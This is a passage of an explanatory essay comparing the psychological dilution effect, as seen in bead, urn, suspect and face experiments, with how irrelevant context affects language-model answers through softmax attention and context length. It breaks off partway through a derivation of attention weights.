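# Does irrelevant context degrade model judgment the way it dilutes human judgment?

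## What irrelevant information is, and four ways it can harm a judgment

People who receive useless details along with useful evidence often make less extreme judgments than people who receive the useful evidence alone. This is called the dilution effect. For example, most people who are told that a student studies three hours a week predict grades well below average. When people are also told that the student keeps plants, which has no apparent bearing on grades, their predictions tend to move back toward the average. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, recount this example from earlier research. A replication, *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, did not find the effect in predictions of grades, so the example is useful mainly as an illustration.

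Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also do worse when someone adds irrelevant text to a question. Researchers disagree about whether models go wrong in the same way people do. One view is that they dilute evidence as people do. Another is that irrelevant content misleads them, which is a different fault, and a third is that capable models mostly disregard it. The dispute matters in practice because developers can limit what a model sees, which might make it safer, less capable, or both.

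### The likelihood ratio

"Irrelevant" has an exact meaning in this field. Suppose the student's grades are either high or low. A detail is diagnostic if it is more likely under one of those answers than under the other, and nondiagnostic if it is equally likely under both. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, state the idea through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its odds form the rule reads:

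posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one answer against the other before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first answer is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If a third of students with high grades keep plants, and so do a third of students with low grades, the ratio is 1. Multiplying the prior odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so learning that a student keeps plants should not change the forecast of their grades.

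Psychologists often use boxes of beads because the probabilities are indisputable. *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes a version with two boxes. Box A's beads are 70% white and 30% red, and box B's are 30% white and 70% red. An experimenter picks a box out of sight, with either box equally likely, then draws beads from it one at a time, putting each one back.

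Suppose the first two beads drawn are white. Box A produces that result with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and box B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability of box A is therefore 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. The next two beads are white and then red. Box A produces that pair with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and box B with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of box A is still 0.845.

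The third white bead raises the probability of box A to 0.927 and the red one brings it back down, so each bead is informative by itself and only the pair carries no information. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, use a cleaner design in which two urns have the same proportion of white balls but different mixtures of two other colors, so each white ball is nondiagnostic on its own. They also point out that people may see a statistically useless detail as useful. The ratio determines how much a judgment should change, but people may change theirs even when it should stay the same.

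With students and plants, there is no box whose contents we can count, so someone has to judge what is irrelevant. This is harder than it looks, because a detail can also be evidence that a student is average. If keeping plants were typical of average students, it would be correct to move the forecast toward the average. Tetlock and Boettger therefore had raters confirm that the useless details did not suggest an average student either.

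### What a model receives

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

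The context is everything the model has in front of it before it answers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares it to working memory in its documentation page *Context windows*, and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. The context window has a limited size and must also hold the answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Intrusion Pathway* that a question usually arrives with retrieved documents, search results, earlier conversation and records of work in progress. The context grows fastest for an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

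Most current models use attention to combine the parts of their context. Each part receives a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1, so added material takes some share from what was there before. Engineers call this "attention dilution", which is confusing because psychologists use "dilution" to mean that an answer becomes less extreme. Giving the evidence a smaller share of attention may or may not have that effect.

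Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users can often set how much a model reasons. For example, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at settings from "none" to "max". The written steps become part of the context, so an irrelevant detail that gets into an early step is available to all the later ones.

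A distractor is irrelevant text added to a task. Researchers use the word loosely, and some of what they call distractors is relevant. Kukreja and colleagues sort context into five kinds, using "The capital of Germany is" as the text to complete. "Germany's capital city is Berlin" gives the answer. "The capital of Germany is Munich" gives a false one. "The capital of France is Paris" concerns another country, "Computers are useful" concerns another subject, and "Calculator" is a stray word. The Munich sentence is diagnostic for a reader who does not know the answer. It is bad evidence, and a reader misled by it has failed to spot a false source. The Paris sentence has no bearing on which German city is the capital, but it can help by showing what form the answer should take.

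### Dilution, distraction, instability and length

Suppose a model is shown two white beads and correctly gives box A a probability of 0.845. Someone then repeats the question with a paragraph about the weather in front of it.

Dilution moves the answer toward the neutral point, here 0.5. For example, the answer might fall to 0.70, which would be correct after only one white bead. After two red beads the correct answer is 0.155, and the same amount of dilution would raise it to 0.30.

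Distraction means that the irrelevant text enters the reasoning or the answer and makes it wrong. For example, the paragraph mentions a red sunset, and the model counts a red bead that nobody drew. After two white beads its answer is again 0.70, so that case alone looks like dilution. After two red beads, the imaginary third red bead lowers the answer from 0.155 to 0.073, which is further from neutral, whereas dilution would move it closer.

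Instability is a change in individual answers in both directions. Some versions of the weather paragraph produce 0.93 and others 0.75, but the average hardly changes. With yes-or-no decisions, the changes can cancel out exactly. If ten loan applicants go from approval to refusal and ten others go from refusal to approval, the approval rate stays the same. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, therefore count changed decisions as well as the average shift.

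A length effect is a loss of performance caused by the longer input, whatever the added words are about. If the weather were replaced with an equal amount of text about anything else, the loss should remain, and it should generally grow if that amount were doubled. Unlike "dilution" or "instability", the term describes a cause without specifying how the answers change. They could in principle become less extreme or just more erratic.

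| | Average answer | Extremity | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Moves toward neutral from either side; over a balanced set of cases, no change | Falls | Probabilities get worse; choices may all survive | Falls where the answer is itself a probability; otherwise needs its own measurement |
| Distraction | Moves toward whatever the text suggests | Rises or falls | Usually falls | Can stay high |
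| Instability | Hardly moves | Varies from answer to answer | Falls if most answers were right to begin with | No fixed pattern |
| Length effect | No fixed direction | No fixed pattern | Falls as the input grows | No fixed pattern |

Confidence and extremity are easy to confuse. In the bead problem they are the same, because the probability is both the answer and a measure of how sure the model is. They can differ in a forecast of grades, where someone can be quite certain that a student is average, or guess a very low grade with little confidence. Tetlock and Boettger therefore asked for the forecast and the confidence in it separately.

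Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, offer a tidy way to separate these patterns, which they developed for models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. They measure how strongly a model favors "yes" over "no" as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. This quantity, the margin, is zero when the model is evenly split. They then relate the margin with the irrelevant text, m₁, to the margin without it, m₀, by a straight line:

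m₁ = a × m₀ + b

A slope *a* between 0 and 1 shrinks every margin by the same proportion, which is dilution. A nonzero intercept *b* pushes every case toward the same answer. In the bead problem, with box A as "yes", two white beads give a margin of 1.69 and two red beads give −1.69. The diluted answers above correspond to a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, and the imaginary red bead corresponds to a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.85. Instability appears as scatter around the line. Distraction does too if each irrelevant text shifts the answer differently, and then the two can be distinguished only by examining the model's reasoning or its wrong answers.

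### Why lower accuracy does not show dilution

Much of the research on models reports only accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right with and without the added text. Watanabe and colleagues remark that the loss of accuracy from irrelevant text is well known, but the direction in which answers shift has received little study. This gap matters because dilution in its pure form need not reduce accuracy.

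This is because a line with no intercept and a slope above zero preserves the sign of every margin, even as the margin shrinks, so a "yes" never becomes a "no". A model whose probability for box A falls from 0.845 to 0.70 still picks box A, and a test that records only the pick will show no harm. The same is true of a question with four options, provided the added text shrinks the gaps between them in proportion. A fall in accuracy therefore usually involves something besides pure dilution, and dilution may be present even when accuracy holds steady.

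Dilution can turn correct decisions into wrong ones in two ways. The first occurs when the decision threshold is away from the neutral point. If a clinic treats only patients whose probability of disease exceeds 0.8, a drop from 0.845 to 0.70 leaves a patient untreated. The second occurs when dilution is combined with a push toward one answer, which changes weakly supported answers first. An intercept of −0.85 with a slope of 1 turns "yes" into "no" for every case whose original margin was between 0 and 0.85. Halving the slope doubles that range, to 1.69, so two white beads are barely enough to keep the answer at even odds.

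A better test is to ask for a probability and score it. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. After two white beads, a forecaster who always answers 0.845 can expect a score of 0.131, and one who always answers 0.70 can expect 0.152. Dilution worsens the score, but distraction would too, so cases on both sides of neutral are still needed to find the direction of the shift. Averages can also mislead. If a model picks box A in all 100 runs without the weather, but in only 85 of 100 when the weather is mentioned, the average falls from 1 to 0.85. This resembles dilution, although no single answer became less extreme.

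Identifying the length effect requires a controlled experiment, because no pattern in a model's answers can isolate it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that longer input harms a model even when it can find and repeat every relevant fact and has nothing to distract it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for retrieval, the task of finding a stated fact in a long text, but leaves it open for reasoning. Liu objects that earlier work did not vary length alone, because each added token also adds content, much of which resembles what the model must find. An experiment can separate length from content by holding length fixed and varying the material, as *MUDDLE* (2026) does by matching documents on a nearby topic with random documents of the same length.

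### Context minimization

Context minimization means giving a model only the material its present task needs. A developer can withhold material from the start, filter it before the model sees it, replace it with a summary, or start a new context that holds little more than the task. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes how this applies to agents, whose tool results, reasoning and messages accumulate until they reach the token limit or cost money without helping. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary so the agent can keep working. A developer can also clear old tool results, or have the agent save notes outside the context and fetch them later.

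Which of these makes sense depends on what causes the harm. If the cause is length, any cut that keeps the evidence helps. But cutting without regard to content may leave misleading passages in place, so if a few of those cause the harm, Liu's advice to "Curate, do not truncate" in retrieval applies.

All of this assumes that someone can tell what the task needs. Crupi and colleagues note that evidence lacks diagnostic value only relative to a particular set of hypotheses. The student's plants are irrelevant to predicting grades but matter a good deal in deciding who should look after a neighbor's greenhouse. An error message that is irrelevant while an agent edits a manual may be the main clue when the agent works on the bug an hour later.

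If the only possibilities are box A and box B, a record of three white beads and one red can be reduced to "two more white than red" without losing any information about which box it is. But suppose there had also been a third box, equally likely at the start, with equal numbers of white and red beads. After the first two white beads, the probability of box A is 0.590. The next two beads, one white and one red, don't help distinguish A from B, but they are more likely to come from the third box than from either of the others, so they should lower the probability of box A to 0.558. A model that had kept only the summary could not make that correction, because the summary is the same after two beads as after four.

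## The dilution effect in people and its explanations

Psychologists found dilution in judgments about beads before they found it in judgments about people. In 1975 James Shanteau published an experiment with the two boxes described above, one with 70% white beads and the other with 30%. The beads came out in the order white, white, white, red, white, red. After every second bead, participants estimated the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box. Hotaling and colleagues give the average estimates:

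| Beads so far | Average estimate | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 69.3% | 84.5% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 64.0% | 84.5% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 60.6% | 84.5% |

The last four beads cancel out and should not have changed the estimate, but it fell by almost nine points. It was also too low from the start. Psychologists use the term "conservatism" for this habit of staying too close to the neutral point. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, attributes both conservatism and dilution to how people combine a new piece of evidence with what they already think.

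Troutman and Shanteau studied nondiagnostic evidence directly in 1977. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, participants judged which urn a series of samples came from, and uninformative samples again moved their answers toward 0.5. The experimenters had chosen the sequences beforehand rather than drawing them at random, so a participant who suspected this could reasonably have wondered why the samples looked as they did. The same complication arises in the experiments on people.

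### The student and the patient

In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley applied the idea to predictions about people, and Zukier ran more experiments in 1982. The example of the student with the plants comes from this work. Tetlock and Boettger recount that participants read that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and that useless details made both the low and the high predictions less extreme. Using both figures was a good choice because, if the details had simply made the student sound more capable, both sets of predictions would have risen.

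In Tetlock and Boettger's version of the experiment, the student is called Robert. Participants learned how many hours he studies, and also that his friends regard him as honest, he plays tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, he describes himself as cheerful and he has never dated one person for longer than two months. In a second scenario, participants judged how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, is to be a child abuser. Some read that he has violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, and others that he wants to adopt a second child and volunteers at a school. The irrelevant details were that he has an IQ of 110, hurt his back skiing, rarely backs down on matters of principle and likes to tell jokes.

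Participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts before they answered. The experimenters told them that they might not find the information useful, and that if they had no basis for a judgment they should give Robert the average grade at their university, about 3.0, or rate David at the midpoint of an 11-point scale. Dilution still appeared, most clearly among participants who expected to have to justify their answers.

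To select useless facts, Tetlock and Boettger extended a procedure from Nisbett and Zukier's work. They had 45 students rate 50 facts for the grades task and 54 for the child-abuse task. The students marked each fact with a plus, a minus or a zero, where zero meant that the fact by itself had no value for the prediction. A fact counted as nondiagnostic only if at least 80% of the raters gave it a zero. Another 15 students then judged the selected facts together and confirmed that they did not become informative in combination.

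Another 40 students rated whether the facts suggested an average person, which would have justified a move toward the average. Again, more than 80% rated each fact as useless rather than as a sign of averageness. The raters were willing to use the "average" label for other facts, since more than half of them applied it to 15 of the 50 facts they saw.

This is careful work, but it measures what students believe about tennis and grades. No one compared the grades of tennis players with those of other students. The raters also judged each fact only as a predictor of grades in general. They did not judge whether it fitted their picture of someone who studies three hours a week, a question that later turned out to be important. A fact can be useless as a predictor and still clash with that picture.

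### Two suspects and an urn

Albertazzi and colleagues set the probabilities themselves, so they did not need raters. They tested 379 participants at the University of Siena. In their Story condition, one of two suspects has committed a series of thefts in a small town. Participants first gave the probability that a particular suspect was guilty. They then received ten clues, one per round, and gave a new answer on a slider from 0 to 1 after each. Each clue had a 45% chance of naming the real thief, a 30% chance of naming the other suspect and a 25% chance of naming neither. Participants knew these figures, saw a reminder of the earlier clues each time and earned more money the closer their answers came to the truth.

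A clue that names a suspect therefore multiplies the odds of his guilt by 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5. If both men start out equally likely to be guilty, one such clue justifies a probability of 0.60, and a lead of four clues justifies 0.835. A clue about the investigation that names neither man should not change the probability.

The other two conditions have the same probabilities. Urn replaces the suspects and clues with two urns and a series of colored balls, and a white ball takes the place of the clue that names nobody. Story No Info keeps the thefts and the suspects but replaces that clue with an explicit message that there is no new information. The table shows what happened after these uninformative rounds.

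| | Story | Urn | Story No Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 128 | 139 | 112 |
| How often people changed their answer | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average size of the change | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| People whose answers best fit a rule of returning to 0.5 | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |
| People whose answers best fit a rule of staying put | 46.9% | 65.5% | 83.0% |

The average sizes include movement in either direction, so they do not by themselves show dilution. They also include some fidgeting with the slider. People in Story No Info changed their answers after well over half of the messages with no information, though usually only slightly. If 0.051 is roughly the size of that fidgeting, the useless clues in Story added about 0.09.

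In Story, many people who had favored one suspect moved to exactly 0.5 after a clue that named neither, even when their previous answer was far from 0.5. When one suspect led by one to four clues, these moves were 15 to 28 percentage points more common in Story than in Story No Info. They were also somewhat more common in Story than in Urn, but that difference was not statistically significant at any size of lead.

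So "dilution" is a slightly misleading word for what happened in Siena. It suggests that everybody's belief became a little weaker. In fact more than a third of the people in Story followed a pattern of discarding all they had learned, nearly half followed a pattern of ignoring the useless clue, and the average of 0.142 describes few of them. (The rest best fit cruder rules, under which people jump to complete certainty after every informative clue.)

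A participant might also have set the slider to 0.5 to be noncommittal while still remembering who the likely thief was. Albertazzi and colleagues tested this by looking at the next informative clue. If participants had kept their earlier belief, their next answer should have built on it. In Story, the next answers were on average 18.9 percentage points away from that prediction, in the direction of a fresh start from 0.5. They were only 3.8 points away from the prediction for a fresh start, a gap small enough to be chance. In Urn, the two figures were 15.6 and 1.7. Participants had apparently stopped using the earlier evidence, although the comparison cannot prove that they were reasoning from 0.5.

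Albertazzi and colleagues then simulated people who reason correctly except that they reset as often as the participants did. To become 95% sure of an answer, the simulated people needed a median of 74 signals at the reset rate from Story and 42 at the rate from Story No Info, compared with 40 for perfect reasoners. At 80%, the difference was much smaller, 17 signals against 14. The simulation extrapolates from ten rounds to many dozens, so these figures only illustrate the possible delay. Still, someone who wants to stop others from reaching a conclusion may be able to do it with true but useless details, which would survive a fact-check.

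### Averaging

The oldest explanation of dilution is that people average evidence when they should accumulate it. Lopes writes the rule, which Shanteau had proposed for the bead task, as a weighted sum:

judgment = w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Each *s* is the answer that one piece of evidence suggests on its own, and each *w* is its share of the influence. The term w₀s₀ is the neutral first impression before any evidence arrives. Shanteau (1980) points out in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making* that because the weights must add up to 1, an item can gain weight only if others lose it, and the judgment is always a compromise among the values that go into it.

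Suppose the first impression is 0.5 with a weight of 1, and then a cue that points to 0.9 arrives with a weight of 3. Dividing by the total weight gives the judgment:

(1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.80

Now add an irrelevant item. It favors neither answer, so its value is 0.5, and it has a weight of 1:

(1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.74

Ten irrelevant items would bring the judgment down to 0.59. Under Bayes' theorem it would not move at all.

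Averaging also produces conservatism, because an average cannot be more extreme than its most extreme component. Two independent cues that each justify a probability of 0.9 together justify 0.988, but the averaging rule with the weights above gives 0.84.

Shanteau's bead results fit this rule closely. If a white bead has the value 1 and a red bead the value 0, each with a weight of 1, and the neutral first impression weighs as much as 3.2 beads, the rule gives 69.2%, 63.9% and 60.9%. The participants gave 69.3%, 64.0% and 60.6%. Three numbers are a weak test, even with only one adjustable quantity, but that quantity accounts for both the low starting point and the later decline.

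Lopes devised a sharper test, in which averaging and Bayes' theorem predict opposite changes in a judgment. Participants played a machinist deciding what was wrong with a milling machine. In one experiment, with 39 students, one possible fault made about 75% of the machine's parts too large, and the other made about 75% too small. Participants saw ten parts, gave a rating, saw ten more parts from the same machine and revised the rating.

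Suppose the first sample has nine large parts and one small, and the second has six large and four small. The second sample is weaker evidence, but it still favors the "too large" fault by nine to one, so confidence in that fault should rise. If people average the samples, their confidence should fall instead, because six out of ten is lower than nine out of ten. Only 25% of revisions went in the correct direction when weaker evidence followed stronger evidence for the same fault, compared with 92% when the stronger evidence came second. A companion experiment, in which 41 students judged whether a machine was faulty at all, gave similar results, with 29% to 35% correct when the weaker evidence came second and 86% to 92% when the stronger evidence did.

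The weaker samples here were relevant evidence, so this is not dilution in the strict sense. It is if anything a worse error, because people became less sure after getting evidence that should have made them surer. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes a courtroom version, adapted from earlier research. One witness is confident that she saw John Smith rob the bank. Another saw only that the robber was a man of Smith's height and race. The second testimony rules out many other people, so it is evidence of Smith's guilt, yet people usually judge him less likely to be guilty after hearing it.

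Lopes doubts that people compute an average. They seem to keep a current answer in mind and move it part of the way toward whatever the newest item suggests. This produces results similar to averaging without any arithmetic, and it explains an error that fixed weights cannot. When participants saw one large part and nine small ones, they rated the probability of the "too large" fault at 0.09. After then seeing eight large parts and two small ones, they raised it to 0.59. But the two samples together contain 9 large parts and 11 small ones, which puts the correct probability at 0.10. With the samples in the opposite order, the final rating was 0.28. The newest item evidently has more influence than the earlier ones, so an irrelevant detail might distort judgment more at the end of a case than at the beginning.

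LaBella and Koehler repeated the urn task in 2004 and, according to Albertazzi and colleagues, found no dilution when participants revised their beliefs step by step. Participants largely ignored the neutral evidence. This is also a problem for Lopes's averaging account, which predicts dilution in precisely that procedure. Hotaling and colleagues count the same paper among the replications of the dilution effect, so the step-by-step procedure, rather than urn tasks in general, probably explains the missing dilution. The Siena experiment, however, also used a step-by-step urn task and did produce resets, though only about a fifth of the participants fit that pattern. A different mix of people, or slightly different instructions, could plausibly push the average effect toward zero.

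Averaging also has trouble explaining the resets. Someone who moves part of the way from 0.8 toward 0.5 ends up at 0.7 or 0.6, and reaches exactly 0.5 only by giving the earlier evidence no weight. Albertazzi and colleagues consider two other mechanisms. One is that a useless clue makes people unsure how to read the evidence as a whole, although this would more naturally produce answers near 0.5 than exactly 0.5. The other is a dislike of unknown odds. An answer of 0.5 earns the same amount whichever suspect is guilty, so it is the safe choice for someone who no longer trusts any particular probability. The experiment measured neither mechanism. Slips of the slider are an unlikely cause, since random errors would not cluster at one number and the slider showed no starting position to draw people there.

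### Faces

Hotaling and colleagues looked for dilution in a task without numbers or verbal descriptions. They blended photographs of two men, the heads of the imaginary Jones and Smith families, and asked 19 students which family each blended face belonged to. A face that is 90% Jones is strong evidence for Jones, and one that is 60% Jones is weak evidence. They blended the top and bottom halves separately so they could combine a strong half with a weak one. They also adjusted the blends for each participant, so that participants chose the right family about 72% of the time from a half of medium strength.

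People recognize faces quickly and without deliberate calculation, and much research on perception finds that they combine visual information almost perfectly. Yet participants were on average less accurate with a whole face than with its stronger half alone. The loss was largest when a weak half accompanied a strong one. It was also larger when the experimenters moved the halves apart sideways, which makes it harder to see them as one face. Turning the faces upside down, which should also have disrupted recognition, did not change the dilution.

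Neither simple theory fits these results. If people combined the halves as Bayes' theorem requires, a weak Jones half would always help a strong one. If they only averaged the halves, two weak halves would be no better than one, but accuracy rose in that case. But the averaging rule that Hotaling and colleagues tested doesn't include a neutral first impression. Lopes's version does, so a second cue of equal value strengthens the judgment, as when the second cue of 0.9 raised it from 0.80 to 0.84 above. That version allows some gain from two weak halves, though the judgment could never go beyond the value of the weak evidence.

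Hotaling and colleagues instead propose a mixture, in which a viewer takes many quick samples of a face, sometimes from the top half, sometimes from the bottom and sometimes from the whole. Each sample moves a running tally one step toward Jones or Smith, and the viewer decides when the tally reaches a threshold. Samples of the whole face combine the evidence properly. Samples of a weak half take the place of samples of the strong half, which lowers accuracy. Splitting the face makes whole-face samples rarer and lowers accuracy further. On this account, dilution depends partly on where people look, and it should shrink when they can take in the evidence at a glance.

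### Similarity to a category

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley had a different explanation for the student. They drew on the representativeness heuristic of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which holds that people predict an outcome by judging how closely a person resembles the typical case of it. According to Tetlock and Boettger, resemblance increases with the features that the person and the typical case share, and decreases with the features that they do not.

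In a simple version, the score is the number of shared features minus the number of unshared ones. If people know only that a student studies three hours a week, he shares one feature with the typical failing student, so the score is 1. Tennis and potted plants are not part of most people's idea of a failing student, so adding them lowers the score to −1. Failure then seems less likely, although neither detail has any bearing on grades.

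Unlike averaging, this explanation predicts that judgments should become more extreme when an irrelevant detail suits the typical case. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, tested this in two experiments and concluded that nondiagnostic details can weaken a prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical they are of the category. In their view, Nisbett and colleagues found dilution because they had happened to choose details that made the student a poorer fit for the category. The pretests could not have revealed this because the raters never judged fit.

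A neutral item in an average can only pull toward neutral, so the reversal is strong evidence for the similarity explanation, at least for descriptions of people. But some apparent reversals might be sensible responses to weak evidence. Suppose the detail is that the student who studies three hours a week also sleeps until noon. If late risers tend to be idle, and idle students tend to get low grades, then sleeping late is evidence of low grades. It is redundant only for someone who already knows how little the student works, and only if sleeping late has no other connection with grades.

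The earlier replication with grades found no dilution, so larger studies of other judgments are useful. In *The Moral Dilution Effect*, McHugh and Igou (2025) ran four studies of moral character with 2,535 participants in total. Irrelevant details made people's opinions of bad actors less harsh and of good actors less favorable. McHugh and Igou had predicted this from the similarity account, because someone with, say, a skiing injury and a fondness for jokes is a less typical villain. They also ruled out the possibility that the details simply humanize a wrongdoer, which would not explain why people admire good actors less. The effect was more robust for bad actors than for good ones.

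Similarity explains the bead results much less well. If people judged by resemblance to the mostly white box, their estimates should have risen during Shanteau's sequence, but they fell. That box was 70% white, and the sample moved closer to that figure, from 100% white (two white beads) to 75% (three white, one red) to 67% (four white, two red).

But some people do judge numerical evidence by resemblance. In Lopes's experiment on whether a machine was faulty, a normal machine made large and small parts about equally often, and a faulty one made large parts 75% of the time. A sample of three large parts and seven small ones favors the normal machine by about 38 to 1, while a sample of five and five favors it by only about 4 to 1. Yet 12 of the 41 participants ranked the five-and-five sample as the strongest evidence for a normal machine, and the three-and-seven sample as the weakest of those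 in its favor. They apparently did so because an even split looks most like what a normal machine should produce. Another 15 participants ranked the samples correctly.

The Siena clues are hard to explain by similarity too. Albertazzi and colleagues avoided describing either suspect directly in the useless clues, most of which were about the investigation. The clues could therefore do little to make either man look more or less like a thief, but people still reset their beliefs. Similarity is probably the better explanation when irrelevant details describe the person being judged, while evidence that arrives piece by piece needs an explanation closer to averaging or starting over.

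### The assumption that what one is told matters

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, argue that dilution comes partly from how people interpret ordinary conversation. People usually mention things for a reason, so someone who asks whether a colleague is reliable and hears that he owns three plants will look for a connection. Participants in an experiment likewise assume that they are meant to use the facts the researcher gives them.

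Igou and Bless gave participants favorable or unfavorable information about a product, with or without useless additions. The additions produced the usual dilution effect, bringing the favorable and unfavorable judgments closer together. But when the experimenters gave participants reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied, the additions no longer had this effect. Participants could still average in the useless facts, which fit the category as well or as badly as before, but they had less reason to think those facts were meant to help.

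Resets almost disappeared in Story No Info, which is consistent with this explanation because a message that there is no new information leaves nothing to interpret. The result is also consistent with averaging, since the message supplies nothing to average, so comparing Story with Story No Info cannot decide between the two. The urn task is more informative because a white ball is drawn by chance, with a probability that participants knew, and nobody chose to mention it. Resets were still clearly more common there than in Story No Info. Hotaling and colleagues used faces instead of remarks, partly to remove the interpretation of language from the experiment.

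Tetlock and Boettger told their participants that the information might be useless and that they could fall back on the average grade. This should have weakened the assumption of relevance, but it did not prevent dilution. Such a general warning may be too mild, because it does not identify which facts are useless. The conversational assumption of relevance therefore seems to be one cause of dilution among several, as Igou and Bless hold, and a strong one when a person supplies the facts.

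### Which of the two judgments is wrong

In a typical dilution experiment, one group sees only useful (diagnostic) evidence and another also sees useless (nondiagnostic) details. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments using a task with objectively correct answers. The usual gap between the two judgments appeared, but it arose because people overestimated the strength of the diagnostic evidence when they saw it alone. They were fairly accurate when they saw both kinds of evidence together. An earlier conference abstract, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, reports the same pattern for simple visual stimuli. These results challenge researchers' tendency to assume that the useless details spoil a sound judgment.

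Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people fill in missing information with biased guesses. Someone who hears only about the student's three hours of study would imagine other details to match, such as missed lectures and late essays. Hearing about the plants and the tennis would replace these guesses with actual information. The moderate prediction would then be the sensible one, because the extreme prediction would rest on imagined details.

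The student materials include no correct grade, so we can't tell from them whether dilution makes forecasts less accurate. Hours of study predict grades imperfectly, so a very low forecast based on them alone may well be too low. A diluted forecast may then be closer to the truth, even though the irrelevant facts don't justify raising it. The bead task does have a correct answer, 84.5%. After seeing two white beads, people already gave estimates below it, and each further pair of beads lowered their estimates more.

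In the Siena study, Albertazzi and colleagues found that participants overreacted to the informative clues, so moving slightly back toward 0.5 after a useless clue would sometimes have improved an answer. A full reset to 0.5 is far too large a correction when one suspect leads by four clues. But the simulated people in their model respond perfectly to informative clues, so they have no overreaction to correct. The simulation may therefore overstate how much resets reduce accuracy in people who do overreact.

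### When dilution is reasonable

The correct answer depends on how the irrelevant detail reached the listener, even where that answer seems obvious. Keeping plants may have a likelihood ratio of 1, but being *told* that someone keeps plants is a separate event, whose ratio can differ.

Suppose a teacher who knows Robert well is describing him to a listener who already puts the probability that his grades are low at 0.8. If his grades were low, the teacher would probably have something more damning to report and would talk about plants only 20% of the time. If they weren't, the teacher would talk about plants 40% of the time. The remark then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 for low grades, which lowers the odds from 4 to 2 and the correct probability from 0.8 to 0.67. This drop looks exactly like dilution, but it is a sound inference from the teacher's not mentioning anything more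 informative.

Jurors in the bank robbery case could reason in a similar way. The second witness's testimony counts against Smith, but jurors might infer that the prosecution called such a weak witness because it could find nobody better. Whether the drop in judged guilt is a mistake depends on what evidence jurors expected the prosecution to produce, which the case description doesn't specify.

The excuse doesn't apply when the listener knows that no one selected the detail. The Siena participants knew how often each kind of clue would appear, and that the useless ones were equally likely whoever was guilty. Returning to 0.5 was therefore an error, though it would be natural in conversation. The same is true of a file in which a clerk has to record everything. A skiing injury will be in it whether or not the patient is dangerous, so a reader who treats the injury as if a friend had mentioned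 it is misapplying a rule that works in conversation.

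## The view that models dilute evidence as people do

One argument for a shared mechanism is that the weights add up to 1 both in the averaging account of human dilution and in the attention that models use to combine their context. A neutral item can therefore gain influence only by reducing the influence of the useful ones. A page of useless text might weaken a model's answer for the same reason that irrelevant details about someone's potted plants weaken a forecast of their grades.

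### Softmax attention, step by step

A model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention happens in units called heads. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set out what one head computes. From the token the model is working on, the head derives a query, a vector that stands for what would be useful at this point. From every token in the context it derives a key, which stands for what that token has to offer, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. Then:

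1. Multiply the query by each key, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives each token a score.
2. Raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score. The results are all positive, and a small lead in score becomes a large one.
3. Divide each result by the total of all the results. These are the attention weights, and they sum to 1.
4. Multiply each value by its weight and add everything up. The sum is the head's output.

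Steps 2 and 3 together are the softmax function. In chatbots, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, and the last token's result determines the next word. Anything in the context can therefore take attention weight away from the evidence when the model answers.

An attention head's weights can match those in human averaging exactly. In the earlier worked example, an irrelevant item cut the useful cue's share from 3/4 to 3/5. A head produces the same shares if it gives the first impression, the cue and the irrelevant item scores of 0, 1.1 and 0, because e to the power 1.1 is about 3.

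### How fast the weight shrinks

Suppose one relevant token scores *d* points higher than each of *n* irrelevant tokens, which all have the same score. The relevant token's weight is then:

w = e^d / (e^d + n)

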